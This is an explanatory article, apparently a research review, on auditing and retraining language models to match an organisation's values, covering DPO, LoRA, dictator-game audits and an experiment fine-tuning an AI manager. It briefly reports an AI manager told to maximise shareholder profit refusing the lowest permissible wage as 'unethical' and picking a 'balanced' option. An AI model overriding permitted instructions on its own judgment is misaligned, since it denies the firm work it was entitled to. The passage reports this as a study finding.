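# Whether fine-tuning a language model to match an organisation's values after a behavioural audit reliably changes its decisions

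## What an organisation can change in a model, and what would count as a reliable change

Organisations use language models to answer customers, sort applications and prepare decisions, but a model may come from its developer with tendencies that don't suit the job. Suppose a retailer uses one to handle refunds. Company policy allows refunds within 30 days, with some discretion for hard cases, and the model makes exceptions far more readily than the firm's own staff would. The firm can measure this tendency, decide how generous the model should be, and retrain it to match. Few experiments directly test whether a retrained model then decides the way the firm wants, including on claims that look little like the ones in its training, and most of those experiments use small models or artificial tasks.

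Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a problem similar to the refund one when it let a model nicknamed Claudius run a shop. Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. Anthropic then placed a second AI agent over it as chief executive. The second agent forbade prices below a 50% margin and refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. A before-and-after comparison from one shop cannot isolate the supervisor's effect, but it illustrates that a firm can also influence a model's decisions from outside the model.

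### Weights, prompts and chance

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it computes these probabilities. The weights are set during training and then stay the same from one customer to the next. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the organisation places before the customer's message. It changes the model's input but not its weights.

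A slight change in the instructions can alter decisions. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail cases in which the written policy is ambiguous, compared service agents with different personas. Agents with a "very helpful" persona denied requests significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one in each of four models. The association was modest (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a complete one). Instead of denying requests, some models paid in full or in part, while others passed the case on.

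The same model with the same prompt can also give two different answers to one claim. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, and that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If "approve" has a probability of 60% and "deny" 40%, the model will ordinarily approve the claim about six times in ten. At temperature zero it always chooses the most likely token, so in theory it approves every time.

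In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman on a large open model at that setting, which produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A busier server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

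One answer per problem is therefore a poor measure of a model's tendency. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times on each query at a temperature of 0.2. The models gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries when choosing emoji for tweets, but were highly consistent on mathematics. Choosing emoji is very different from deciding refunds, though a claim under a vague policy is probably closer to a judgement call than to arithmetic.

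A behavioural audit puts a set of controlled decision problems to the model many times and records how often it chooses each option. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for this repetition, because it makes a 60/40 tendency look like a firm rule. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a true/false example from earlier work in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and shifted its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

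### From the first audit to the second

Yan Leng, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who co-developed a behavioural audit called SUVA, describes the process in McCombs School of Business' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior*. An organisation first measures the model's value profile, which is the relative weight its choices give to different values or groups of people, and compares it with a target profile. If the two differ too much, the organisation picks another model or adjusts this one through prompts or fine-tuning. Leng gives the example of a firm training a customer-service agent to be "more generous or less so". The organisation then audits again, and Leng advises repeating the audit with every new version.

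For the refund desk, the first audit might show that the model approves 70% of a set of borderline claims when the firm wants 50%. Management chooses that target and may choose badly, but a reliable change would move the model to 50% either way. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* that an assistant tuned to support a firm's mission may reinforce flawed goals, such as putting speed ahead of users' safety.

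An auditor can ask a model what it values, or give it cases and see what it chooses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics for what these methods find. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions on concrete, detailed cases. The two can differ, and how much they differ depends partly on how the auditor asks.

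In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. For stated preferences, they had each model choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against one another. They then correlated the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, it rose, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation to near zero or below for many models, because so few clear choices remained to rank. So an organisation that changes its question format between the first audit and the second may record a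 shift that its training did not cause. A retrained model's description of itself as strict is also not enough to show that it turns down refunds.

### The means of adjustment

The system prompt is the easiest thing for an organisation to change. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values as instructions before the dilemmas. A few small models came modestly closer to their stated ranking, many moved further from it, and the Claude models consistently did worse. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about prompts. They sort values by the least intensive intervention that moves them, ranging from prompts through step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning to pre-training (the original training on huge amounts of text). For ten values in each of two small open models, they assigned 13 of the 20 cases to prompts alone and four to fine-tuning. The two results need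 not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues used survey items and Mahajan and colleagues used choices in dilemmas. A prompt may change what a model states more easily than what it chooses when 16 values compete.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights using example requests paired with the answers the organisation wants, such as 2,000 past refund claims with the decisions its best staff wrote. Training makes each token of those answers more probable, given the request and the preceding tokens. Each example shows the right answer without a wrong one for comparison, so the model has to learn which refunds are acceptable from the approvals and denials alone.

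LoRA reduces the number of weights that such training has to adjust, and an organisation can combine it with SFT or with the preference training described below. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, it now computes Wx + BAx, and only the narrow matrices A and B are trained. In GPT-3, the largest model they used, a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide holds about 151 million weights; with a width ("rank") of 4, A and B together hold about 98,000. The file that stores the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though its small size is not evidence that the change in behaviour is small. Subtracting BA restores the original model, so an organisation can undo the change. Hu and colleagues measured performance on language tasks, where LoRA did about as well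 as full fine-tuning.

Activation steering changes the signals that pass between a model's layers while it runs, without changing the weights. A developer can record these signals for strict replies and for generous ones, take the average difference, and add some multiple of it each time the model answers. The developer can adjust the multiple to make the steering stronger or weaker, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

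Not every organisation can use all of these. Broestl and colleagues observe that many firms have little or no control over how the assistants they buy tend to behave, beyond choosing a different product or using whatever fine-tuning the developer offers. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Firms that relied on it can still write system prompts, switch to another supplier, or train an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

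### What preference training rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies the wrong answer that SFT leaves out. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), each training example is a request with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a borderline claim, the preferred answer might offer a repair and the rejected one a full refund. A frozen copy of the model from before this training serves as the reference. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for one pair:

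loss = −log σ( β × (w − l) )

Here w is the log-ratio of the preferred answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference. The rejected answer's log-ratio is l. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the reference during training.

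With β = 0.1, the model and its reference are identical at the start, so w and l are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. If training then raises w by 2, the preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before, and if it lowers l by 3, the rejected answer becomes about 20 times less probable. The gap w − l is now 5, so β × (w − l) is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474. This pair also has less effect on the weights than it did at the start, because each training step scales its effect by σ(β × (l − w)), which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. Pairs that the model still has in the wrong order have a larger effect.

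The loss depends only on the gap. If w had fallen by 1 and l by 6, the loss would also be 0.474, even though the preferred answer would be less probable than when training began and some third answer would have gained the lost probability. A falling loss therefore shows that the model ranks repair above refund more strongly than it used to, but not that it will offer the repair.

The formula also doesn't specify how the model should decide claims outside the training set. Suppose every training claim that the firm wanted refused was both late and for expensive goods. A model could reach the same loss by learning to refuse late claims or by learning to refuse claims for expensive goods, but the two rules would give different decisions on a late claim for a cheap kettle. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters,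 and left its behaviour outside the training distribution for further work.

### Six tests of a reliable change

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and it helps to separate them:

1. Target: over repeated runs, the adjusted model's choices match the target profile within a margin that the organisation set beforehand.
2. Held-out problems: the match also appears on problems of the same kind that training did not use.
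3. Transfer: the change carries over to a different kind of task, for instance from refunds to late fees.
4. Rewording and added context: the decisions stay put when the same problem comes in other words, in another order, or with extra material that should not matter.
5. Side effects: values and behaviours that the training was not meant to alter stay where the first audit found them.
6. Persistence: the change survives later training for other purposes.

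A model can pass the first test by memorising the training cases, which is why the second test is needed. The second test should measure individual decisions as well as the average, because a model can reach a 50% approval rate while approving the wrong half of the cases.

A model that succeeds on held-out refund claims may have learned a habit about refunds and nothing broader. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a standard set of allocation questions to measure how much weight models give to other people's payoffs, then looked at how the same models played a game of cooperation. On average, a model's answers to the questions did not predict how it played. The models had not been retrained toward a value profile, so the result concerns measurement, not training. But if two tasks that both seem to measure generosity disagree before any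 training, an organisation has little reason to assume that training on one will carry over to the other. A firm whose model handles only refunds does not need it to carry over.

A change may carry over to new tasks but still depend on how the prompt is phrased. In the same study, the models' measured preferences varied with the type of prompt, including whether the models had to choose for themselves or predict others' choices, and showed signs of depending on the order of the options. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which studies how models share money, used neutral rewordings written by hand because model-generated ones may not be neutral. Context matters too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models records of earlier cases when they made approval decisions under criteria paraphrased from public policies, including Best Buy's returns policy and Apple's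 warranty. The past cases had statistically significant effects in both models tested (p = 0.0002 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons). If a firm audits its model on claims alone and then connects it to an archive of old ones, the audit doesn't cover the setup the firm actually runs.

All four of these tests measure only the value the firm set out to change. A model could pass every one and still have become curt with customers, or less forthcoming about their legal rights. Whether a wider change counts as transfer or a side effect depends on what the organisation wants. If a model trained to be stricter about refunds also becomes stricter about late fees, one firm will count that as success and another as a side effect. The reference model in DPO offers limited protection against side effects, because the loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on the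 answers in the training pairs.

The second audit examines the model on one date, so it does not show whether the change will last. If the firm later trains the same model on a new product catalogue, that training may undo the earlier change unless someone includes refund cases. The firm may also have to replace the model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models, and will shut down those based on GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. The firm's old audit may not apply to the replacement, even one from the same model family, because Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases within a family have different value profiles.

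## What a behavioural audit measures: dividing points in the dictator game

Leng's audit, SUVA, which she built with Yuan Yuan of the University of California, Davis, is based on the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide money or points with another player, who has no say. Economists use the game to measure generosity because the other player can't reward or punish the dictator. *Benevolent Dictators?* cites a review of human experiments which found that people give away about 28% on average.

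Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, turn the game into a choice between two options. They prompt the model to imagine that it is taking part in a lab experiment with an anonymous Person A. Option B1 might give the model 600 points and Person A nothing, while B2 gives each 400. Every payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. Excluding pairs of identical options leaves 240 problems, and Leng and Yuan run each problem five times on each model, for 1,200 runs per model.

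They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four of Meta's LLaMA models (LLaMA 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion), and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to today's models, though the method would work on newer ones. The journal *Information Systems Research* has since published the work as *SUVA*.

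### From choices to a score

A simple count of generous choices would mix up different motives. In the example, B2 is more equal and also has the larger total (800 points against 600), so a model could pick it for either reason. Leng and Yuan separate the motives with a regression over all the problems:

choice = β₀ + β₁ × self-interest + β₂ × competition + β₃ × difference aversion + β₄ × social welfare + error

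The choice counts as +1 for B1 and −1 for B2. Each motive is +1 if it favours B1, −1 if it favours B2, and 0 if it favours neither. Self-interest favours the option that gives the model more points, and competition favours the one that puts it further ahead of Person A. Difference aversion favours the option with the smaller gap, and social welfare favours the one with the larger total. In the example, self-interest and competition are +1 and the other two are −1. Other payoffs give different combinations of these values, which lets the regression estimate a separate weight for each motive. A model that always took the larger payoff for itself would have a self-interest weight of about 1.

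Most of the models scored below 1. Many gave moderate weight to social welfare, though LLaMA 2 13B was an exception, and hardly any gave much weight to competition. LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral had fairly strong difference aversion, at about 0.4 to 0.5.

The more capable GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than the weaker ones, but the more capable LLaMA models were more self-interested. This supports Leng's advice, reported by the McCombs School of Business, to repeat the audit with every new version because the values could change unpredictably. However, the comparison mixes differences in size with differences in version, so it doesn't show how much a routine update changes a model.

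### Reading values from the written reasoning

SUVA stands for state, understanding, value and action. The state is the prompt, which includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Understanding covers the sentences in the model's reasoning that restate the task, value covers those that mention a consideration such as fairness, and action is the final choice. The model's reasoning becomes part of its input when it makes that choice. Leng and Yuan use "value" as a label for text and make no claim about mental states.

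GPT-4o, which was not one of the audited models, labelled each sentence using a list of values with definitions and examples, and a research assistant checked 100 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning. The example for altruism is "By choosing B1, A will get more in their payoff." A model could write that sentence and then choose B2, so the label shows only that the model mentioned a consideration, not that it favoured it. LLaMA 3 8B mentioned self-interest in practically every reply in the basic game, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about that model's choice from the mention.

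To find out whether the reasoning predicts the choice, Leng and Yuan trained a standard prediction program on the payoffs and the values mentioned in the reasoning, then tested it on payoffs it had not seen. It predicted 97.8% of GPT-4's choices in the basic game. The lowest figure was 73.9%, for GPT-3.5 in a version where the model learns how Person A treated somebody else. Only 9 of the 32 results in Leng and Yuan's table are above 90%, although they describe accuracy as above that level for most models and games. Because the program also used the payoffs, even the high figures don't show how much the stated values contributed.

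Their second analysis deals with this problem by comparing different replies to the same prompt, which holds the payoffs constant. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or either LLaMA 3 model mentioned social welfare, the probability of the generous choice was about 30 percentage points higher. When the GPT models mentioned self-interest, it was 15 to 25 points lower. Leng and Yuan treat these effects as causal because replies to the same prompt differ only through random token sampling. I am more cautious, because a sentence about the total payoff may come with other sentences that point the same way, and the analysis can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would insert or delete only that sentence and let the model finish the reply.

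Instructing a model to reason also affects its choices. GPT-4 and Mixtral chose more generously with the instruction, while LLaMA 3 70B chose more selfishly. An audit should therefore ask for written reasoning only if the firm's own setup does.

### The same cue in a game, at a help desk and in an office

Leng and Yuan also told the models whether they had something in common with Person A, such as a home town, a school, a favourite painter or the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope. Each model played 9,600 times, half with a partner from its own group and half with one from another. Sharing a group raised the weight on social welfare by 0.40 in LLaMA 3 70B and 0.19 in GPT-4, and both models became less self-interested. The other six models showed small effects or none.

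The McCombs School of Business reports that some models shifted by up to 40 percentage points toward social welfare, which probably refers to the 0.40. But choices run from −1 to +1, a scale two units wide, so an extra 0.40 raises the probability of choosing the larger total in any one problem by 20 percentage points. The fall in self-interest can add to this when the two motives conflict.

The study then tests the models on tasks closer to a firm's own. In one, GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral each acted as a chatbot for a streaming or audio service after a 24-hour outage and decided how many free hours to give a customer who complained. GPT-4 gave considerably more (0.87 to 1.24 standard deviations) to customers who had praised the service in public or had a tie to the company, such as a degree from the chief executive's university. Mixtral favoured these customers less strongly (by about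 0.5 standard deviations), although it had shown no substantial group effect in the game. Few firms would want to compensate customers according to where they studied, and auditing Mixtral with the game alone would not have revealed this tendency.

In another task, the model led a two-person team and divided a $1,000 bonus with a colleague who had contributed equally. A shared affiliation did not significantly change the division by GPT-4 or LLaMA 3 70B, the two models with the largest group effects in the dictator game. GPT-4 gave much more to a colleague who had helped it before, while Mixtral's division hardly changed whatever it was told about the colleague. McCombs School of Business reports that the models were more inclined to split evenly in the workplace task than in the game. This may be because the workplace prompt states that both people contributed equally, whereas nobody in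 the dictator game has earned anything, rather than because of the workplace setting itself.

An audit score is an average over the problems that the auditor chose, and these results show how much that choice can matter. Suppose half the claims in the refund audit come from customers who have praised the firm. The model approves 90% of those claims and 50% of the rest, so its overall approval rate is 70%, which management wants to reduce to 50%. Training lowers both rates by 20 points, and the overall rate in the second audit is 50%. At the real refund desk, only one customer in ten mentions having praised the firm. The original model would have approved 54% of claims there, close to the target, and the retrained one approves 34%. Reporting the two groups separately, or estimating how much weight the model gives to each group of stakeholders, would have revealed the problem before training.

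### The untested step

In the October 2024 version of their study, Leng and Yuan tested whether models differ in how they divide points and whether context changes the division. They did not fine-tune any model, so their data don't show whether fine-tuning can bring a model to a target profile. Both they and the university's account only suggest fine-tuning as an option.

Leng and Yuan tried to change the models' behaviour only through prompts. They gave GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral strategies taken from participants in an earlier human experiment, such as trying to earn as much as possible or trying to choose equal payoffs. Each strategy pushed the choices in the expected direction, and all three models showed the most difference aversion when the prompt mentioned fairness. Age, gender and donation history made no significant difference. So a prompt that names a strategy can change how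 a model plays this game, but Leng and Yuan did not test whether it also changes decisions at a help desk or in an office.

### Stated values against chosen actions

Asking a model about its values would take less work than running thousands of games. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used a framework called ValueActionLens to test how closely such answers match a model's choices. The framework covers 132 scenarios, which combine 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, health and religion. For each scenario, seven models stated whether they agreed with each of 56 values. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task.

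They measured the match between statement and action with an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, and the models ranged from 0.179 (GPT-3.5-turbo) to 0.564 (GPT-4o-mini). These scores are low even though statement and action differed in only 14% to 19% of 7,392 comparisons per model, because this F1 score ignores every case in which the model both endorsed the value and acted on it, and the models endorsed most values. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, a model endorses the value and acts on it in 75, rejects it in both statement and action in 10, and contradicts itself in 15. The match rate is 85%, but the F1 score is 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 15), or about 0.57.

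The low score means a firm cannot assume that the model will avoid acting on values it rejects when asked. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Not every mismatch is incoherent, though. One model endorsed loyalty and then chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them, which could reflect a preference for honesty over loyalty. The match also varied by setting, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 0.67 in scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 in those set in the Philippines.

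In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap using more realistic problems. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used two language models to write possible responses, each reflecting one of ten basic values. Ten models chose among four responses at a time and filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about the same values. The two value profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average. For 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was 0.41, so their questionnaire answers were not a much better guide to their choices.

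Recognising a value was much easier for the models. Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the response that best reflected it, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models were told to answer as a person who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, averaging 3.9%. A model can therefore recognise which response fits a firm's values and still apply those values less reliably in a role.

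This makes a questionnaire a poor substitute for a set of decisions. It doesn't refute SUVA's finding that reasoning predicts choices, because SUVA takes its stated values from text that the model writes immediately before choosing.

### How much the wording matters

Models' choices can be quite stable. In the same study, Huang and colleagues tried five wordings of each prompt. The value profiles based on choices varied by 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for those based on the questionnaire. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1 made no significant difference in the four models they checked. But these results are averages over thousands of questions, so changes in individual answers could cancel out.

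The ten models' profiles were also almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The average human profile correlated with theirs at 0.99, although individual people differed greatly. Perhaps some of the responses were better advice than others, and nearly everyone's average reflects that. Whatever the reason, an audit that gives every model the same ranking of values won't help a firm choose between them.

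Leng and Yuan also report stable results. Their three strongest models played much the same way at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, and changing the value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000 made little difference. This is reassuring if the aim is a repeatable measurement, but most managers would worry about a refund model whose decisions varied so little with the sum at stake.

*Benevolent Dictators?* tested the effect of wording more extensively. It had eight models divide an amount freely instead of choosing between two options, and it ran ten neutral wordings ten times each in every setting. The experiments varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, with eight versions of each. Most models tended toward an even split. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to it almost throughout, but Gemini's division varied widely, and it was far more generous when the prompt offered "BTC" than when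 it offered "Bitcoin". Short system prompts mostly had small effects, while a long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous. Each model also converted its own free-form answer into numbers, so some of the variation may come from errors in that step. The dictator game is famous enough that a model may recognise it as a test.

The form of a question can matter as much as its wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single set of dollar values could explain six models' answers to different types of query in three domains. For example, a model that values one item at $50 and another at $40 should prefer the first when both cost the same. The models' answers persistently disagreed across query types. Like the results of Mahajan and colleagues, this is a reason to use the same question format in both audits.

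Even with the format fixed, if both audits use a single wording, a drop from 70% approvals to 50% may be real for that wording and absent in others. Running both audits in the same ten wordings takes about ten times as many queries, but it shows whether the approval rate fell in all ten or mostly in three or four.

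## An AI manager trained on the priorities of three kinds of firm

Unlike Leng and Yuan, Joshua Foster and Shannon Rawski carried out the whole process in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*. They audited a language model acting as a firm's manager, tried to change its priorities with prompts, fine-tuned it toward target profiles written as exact numbers, and audited it again. Foster is an economist and Rawski studies organisational behaviour, both at Western University in Ontario. The test is unusually direct, though the firm is imaginary and the manager sets wages and prices instead of dealing with customers.

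The manager was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the prompts.

### Four groups and one formula

The imaginary firm makes a single product. The more it makes, the lower the price at which it can sell everything (price = α − βQ, where Q is the quantity). It also chooses a wage, W, and how much to spend on benefits to the public, such as donations or environmental projects, at a level R between 0 and 1. Each of 1,000 problems varies one of these three decisions, keeps the other two fixed, and offers the manager two to five options. Every option has consequences for four groups:

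- Shareholders receive the profit, which is revenue minus all costs, including wages and social spending.
- Employees gain (W − ω) × λQ, where ω is the lowest wage they would accept and λQ is the amount of labour the firm needs.
- Consumers gain βQ²/2, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.
- Society gains R × εQ, where ε is the largest benefit that each unit of output can bring.

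The prompt gives all four outcomes in dollars, so the manager only has to decide whose dollars matter most. A higher wage moves money from shareholders to employees, dollar for dollar. Social spending gives society between $4.50 and $11 for each dollar it takes from shareholders, under the ranges that Foster and Rawski used. A change in quantity affects all four groups.

The firm's priorities take the form of a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard tool in economics for combining several quantities into one score:

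U = (θ₁ × shareholders^ρ + θ₂ × employees^ρ + θ₃ × consumers^ρ + θ₄ × society^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The four weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each group counts. The parameter ρ controls how readily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another. Suppose there are only two groups, with equal weights. If ρ is 1, giving one group $100 and the other nothing scores 50, the same as giving each $50. If ρ is 0.5, the even split still scores 50, but the uneven one scores only (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0)² = 25.

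Foster and Rawski defined three target profiles. The profit-maximising firm puts all its weight on shareholders. The "symmetric" firm gives each group a weight of 0.25, with ρ at 0.75. The non-profit gives shareholders no weight, employees and consumers 0.40 each, and society 0.20, with ρ at 0.25.

### Working back from choices to weights

Where SUVA used a regression, the estimation here starts from the CES formula and assumes that the manager usually, though not always, picks the option with the highest score. The probability of option j is

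P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + …)

with one term below the line for each option. Two options that score 2 and 1 would have probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A computer then searches for the weights and the value of ρ that make the manager's actual choices as likely as possible. If the manager keeps choosing high wages at the shareholders' expense, the search will settle on a large weight for employees.

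Under this method, a manager that makes more random mistakes than the formula allows for can look like one with different values, because the formula fixes the amount of randomness in advance and the weights must add up to 1. If a manager cares only about profit but sometimes picks a high wage by accident, the search can account for those accidents only by giving employees some weight. In slides on the same project, Foster and Rawski revise the method by adding a parameter for how strongly the model responds to differences in the score and using the temperature setting as a known measure of randomness. The weights below come from the original method.

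The formula also assumes that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of the first two, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios and found that they violated this assumption. The models' preferences also changed with the prompt. Foster and Rawski's task is different, but its problems have two to five options, so a similar violation would distort the weights.

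### The audit and the identity prompts

In the first audit, the model gave employees a weight of 0.381 and shareholders 0.339. It gave much less weight to society (0.151) and consumers (0.128). Foster and Rawski treat these as the model's native preferences, measured without any context. However, the larger model that wrote the prompts did not keep them neutral. In one printed example, it told the manager that the goal is to balance the interests of different stakeholders, although its instructions prohibited any guidance on whom to consider. Some of the weight on employees may be a response to such hints.

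For the second study, Foster and Rawski randomly assigned each of the 1,000 problems to one of the three firm types, roughly 333 per type. The system prompt named an industry and a strategic goal. For example, a for-profit car maker wanted a growing share of the electric vehicle market, while a non-profit in the same industry promoted shared mobility. The prompts also contained a more direct instruction, which their slides give for all three types. The for-profit manager had to explain why the option with the highest shareholder return was best, the symmetric manager had to argue for treating all groups as equally as possible, and the non-profit manager had to argue for the joint interests of customers, employees and society.

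The table compares the weights from these two studies with the targets and with the weights after fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from Foster and Rawski's figures, though they do not report it. It adds up the absolute differences between each row's four weights and the target, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible result.

| Firm type | Model | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society | Summed error |
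|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| | Original | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 | 1.32 |
| | Prompted | 0.573 | 0.414 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.85 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| Symmetric | Target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| | Original | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 | 0.44 |
| | Prompted | 0.340 | 0.422 | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.52 |
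| | Fine-tuned | 0.226 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.177 | 0.19 |
| Non-profit | Target | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |
| | Original | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.151 | 0.68 |
| | Prompted | 0.301 | 0.348 | 0.162 | 0.189 | 0.60 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.138 | 0.240 | 0.352 | 0.270 | 0.42 |

The for-profit prompt, which instructed the manager to put shareholders first, raised the weight on shareholders by 0.234, almost entirely by reducing the weights on consumers and society. Foster and Rawski write that the weight on employees fell, though not significantly, but their figures show a rise from 0.381 to 0.414. The non-profit prompt lowered the weight on shareholders by only 0.038, and the symmetric prompt moved the model slightly further from its target.

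Foster described the same resistance in an article from Ivey Business School. He had made AI agents responsible for maximising shareholder profit and had them choose among wages the employees would accept. The lowest wage was the most profitable, but the model argued that paying it would be unethical. In a reply for the for-profit firm in Foster and Rawski's slides, the AI manager calls for "a more balanced approach" and picks an option that pays shareholders $731.90 and employees $1,627.45.

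A clearer prompt might have narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. No prompt gave the manager the numerical weights, so a non-profit manager could not have known that consumers should count twice as much as society. The obvious prompt to try would have stated the formula. The printed for-profit prompt also contradicts itself. It tells the manager to consider the wider social and environmental effects of its choices, then to argue for always putting shareholders first. The problem that follows adds that the manager must balance the welfare of all stakeholders.

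### Training on 10,000 problems per firm

For each firm type, Foster and Rawski generated 10,000 problems and used the target formula to find the best option in each. They then produced pairs of written answers for DPO, in which the preferred answer argued for the best option and the rejected one argued for a randomly chosen alternative. They trained the model on each pair once, in batches of 16, for a total of 625 weight updates.

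Fine-tuning brought all three models closer to their targets than prompting did. Compared with the original model, the summed error fell by 59% for the profit firm, 56% for the symmetric firm and 39% for the non-profit. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the trained weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the targets, but eight of the twelve differed significantly, and they call the support for their prediction "mixed".

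That standard suits a firm poorly, because the result of a statistical test depends on the precision of the measurement as well as the size of the error. The symmetric model's weight on employees missed its target by 0.037 and failed the test. The non-profit model's weight on consumers missed by 0.048 and passed, because the estimate was less precise. A fixed margin avoids this problem. With a margin of 0.05 per weight, the symmetric model would still fail on consumers and society, the profit model on shareholders and employees, and the non-profit model on everything except consumers.

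Training moved some weights the wrong way. The original model's weight on employees was 0.381, close to the non-profit target of 0.40, and training reduced it to 0.240. The weight on society went from slightly too low to too high. A firm that looked only at the overall improvement would not notice that its new AI manager gives employees less weight than the old one did.

The profit model's result is the most puzzling of the three, because it had the largest summed error on the easiest task. It only had to find the largest number next to the word "shareholders". Perhaps the model kept some of its preference for paying employees well. It may also have sometimes picked the wrong option at random, which the estimation would turn into a weight on employees. Or DPO may have taught it to rank the better answers higher without making it produce them. Foster and Rawski do not report how often each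 model picked the best option. That figure would help to separate these explanations, and it would give a firm more useful information than the weights do.

Two drafts of the study are also inconsistent. Foster and Rawski describe the firm's effect on society as pollution it can pay to reduce in the earlier draft, and as a benefit it can pay to provide in the later one. The AI manager's prompts would therefore show society losing money in the first version and gaining it in the second, but all 28 estimated weights are the same in both drafts to three decimal places. The figures in the later draft's sample problems also fit the earlier formula better. In one problem, the firm provides 1% of the possible benefit on 7.88 units of output, which the later formula values at no more than about $43 to society, but the prompt gives $3,581.

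Perhaps only the description changed between the drafts, not the experiment. Until this is resolved, the weights on society deserve less trust than the others. The values of ρ are uncertain too. The later draft's table lists 0.912 for the symmetric model and 0.333 for the non-profit, both statistically compatible with their targets. In the earlier draft, Foster and Rawski list the two numbers the other way round, which would make neither compatible with its target.

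### One wage problem under different weights

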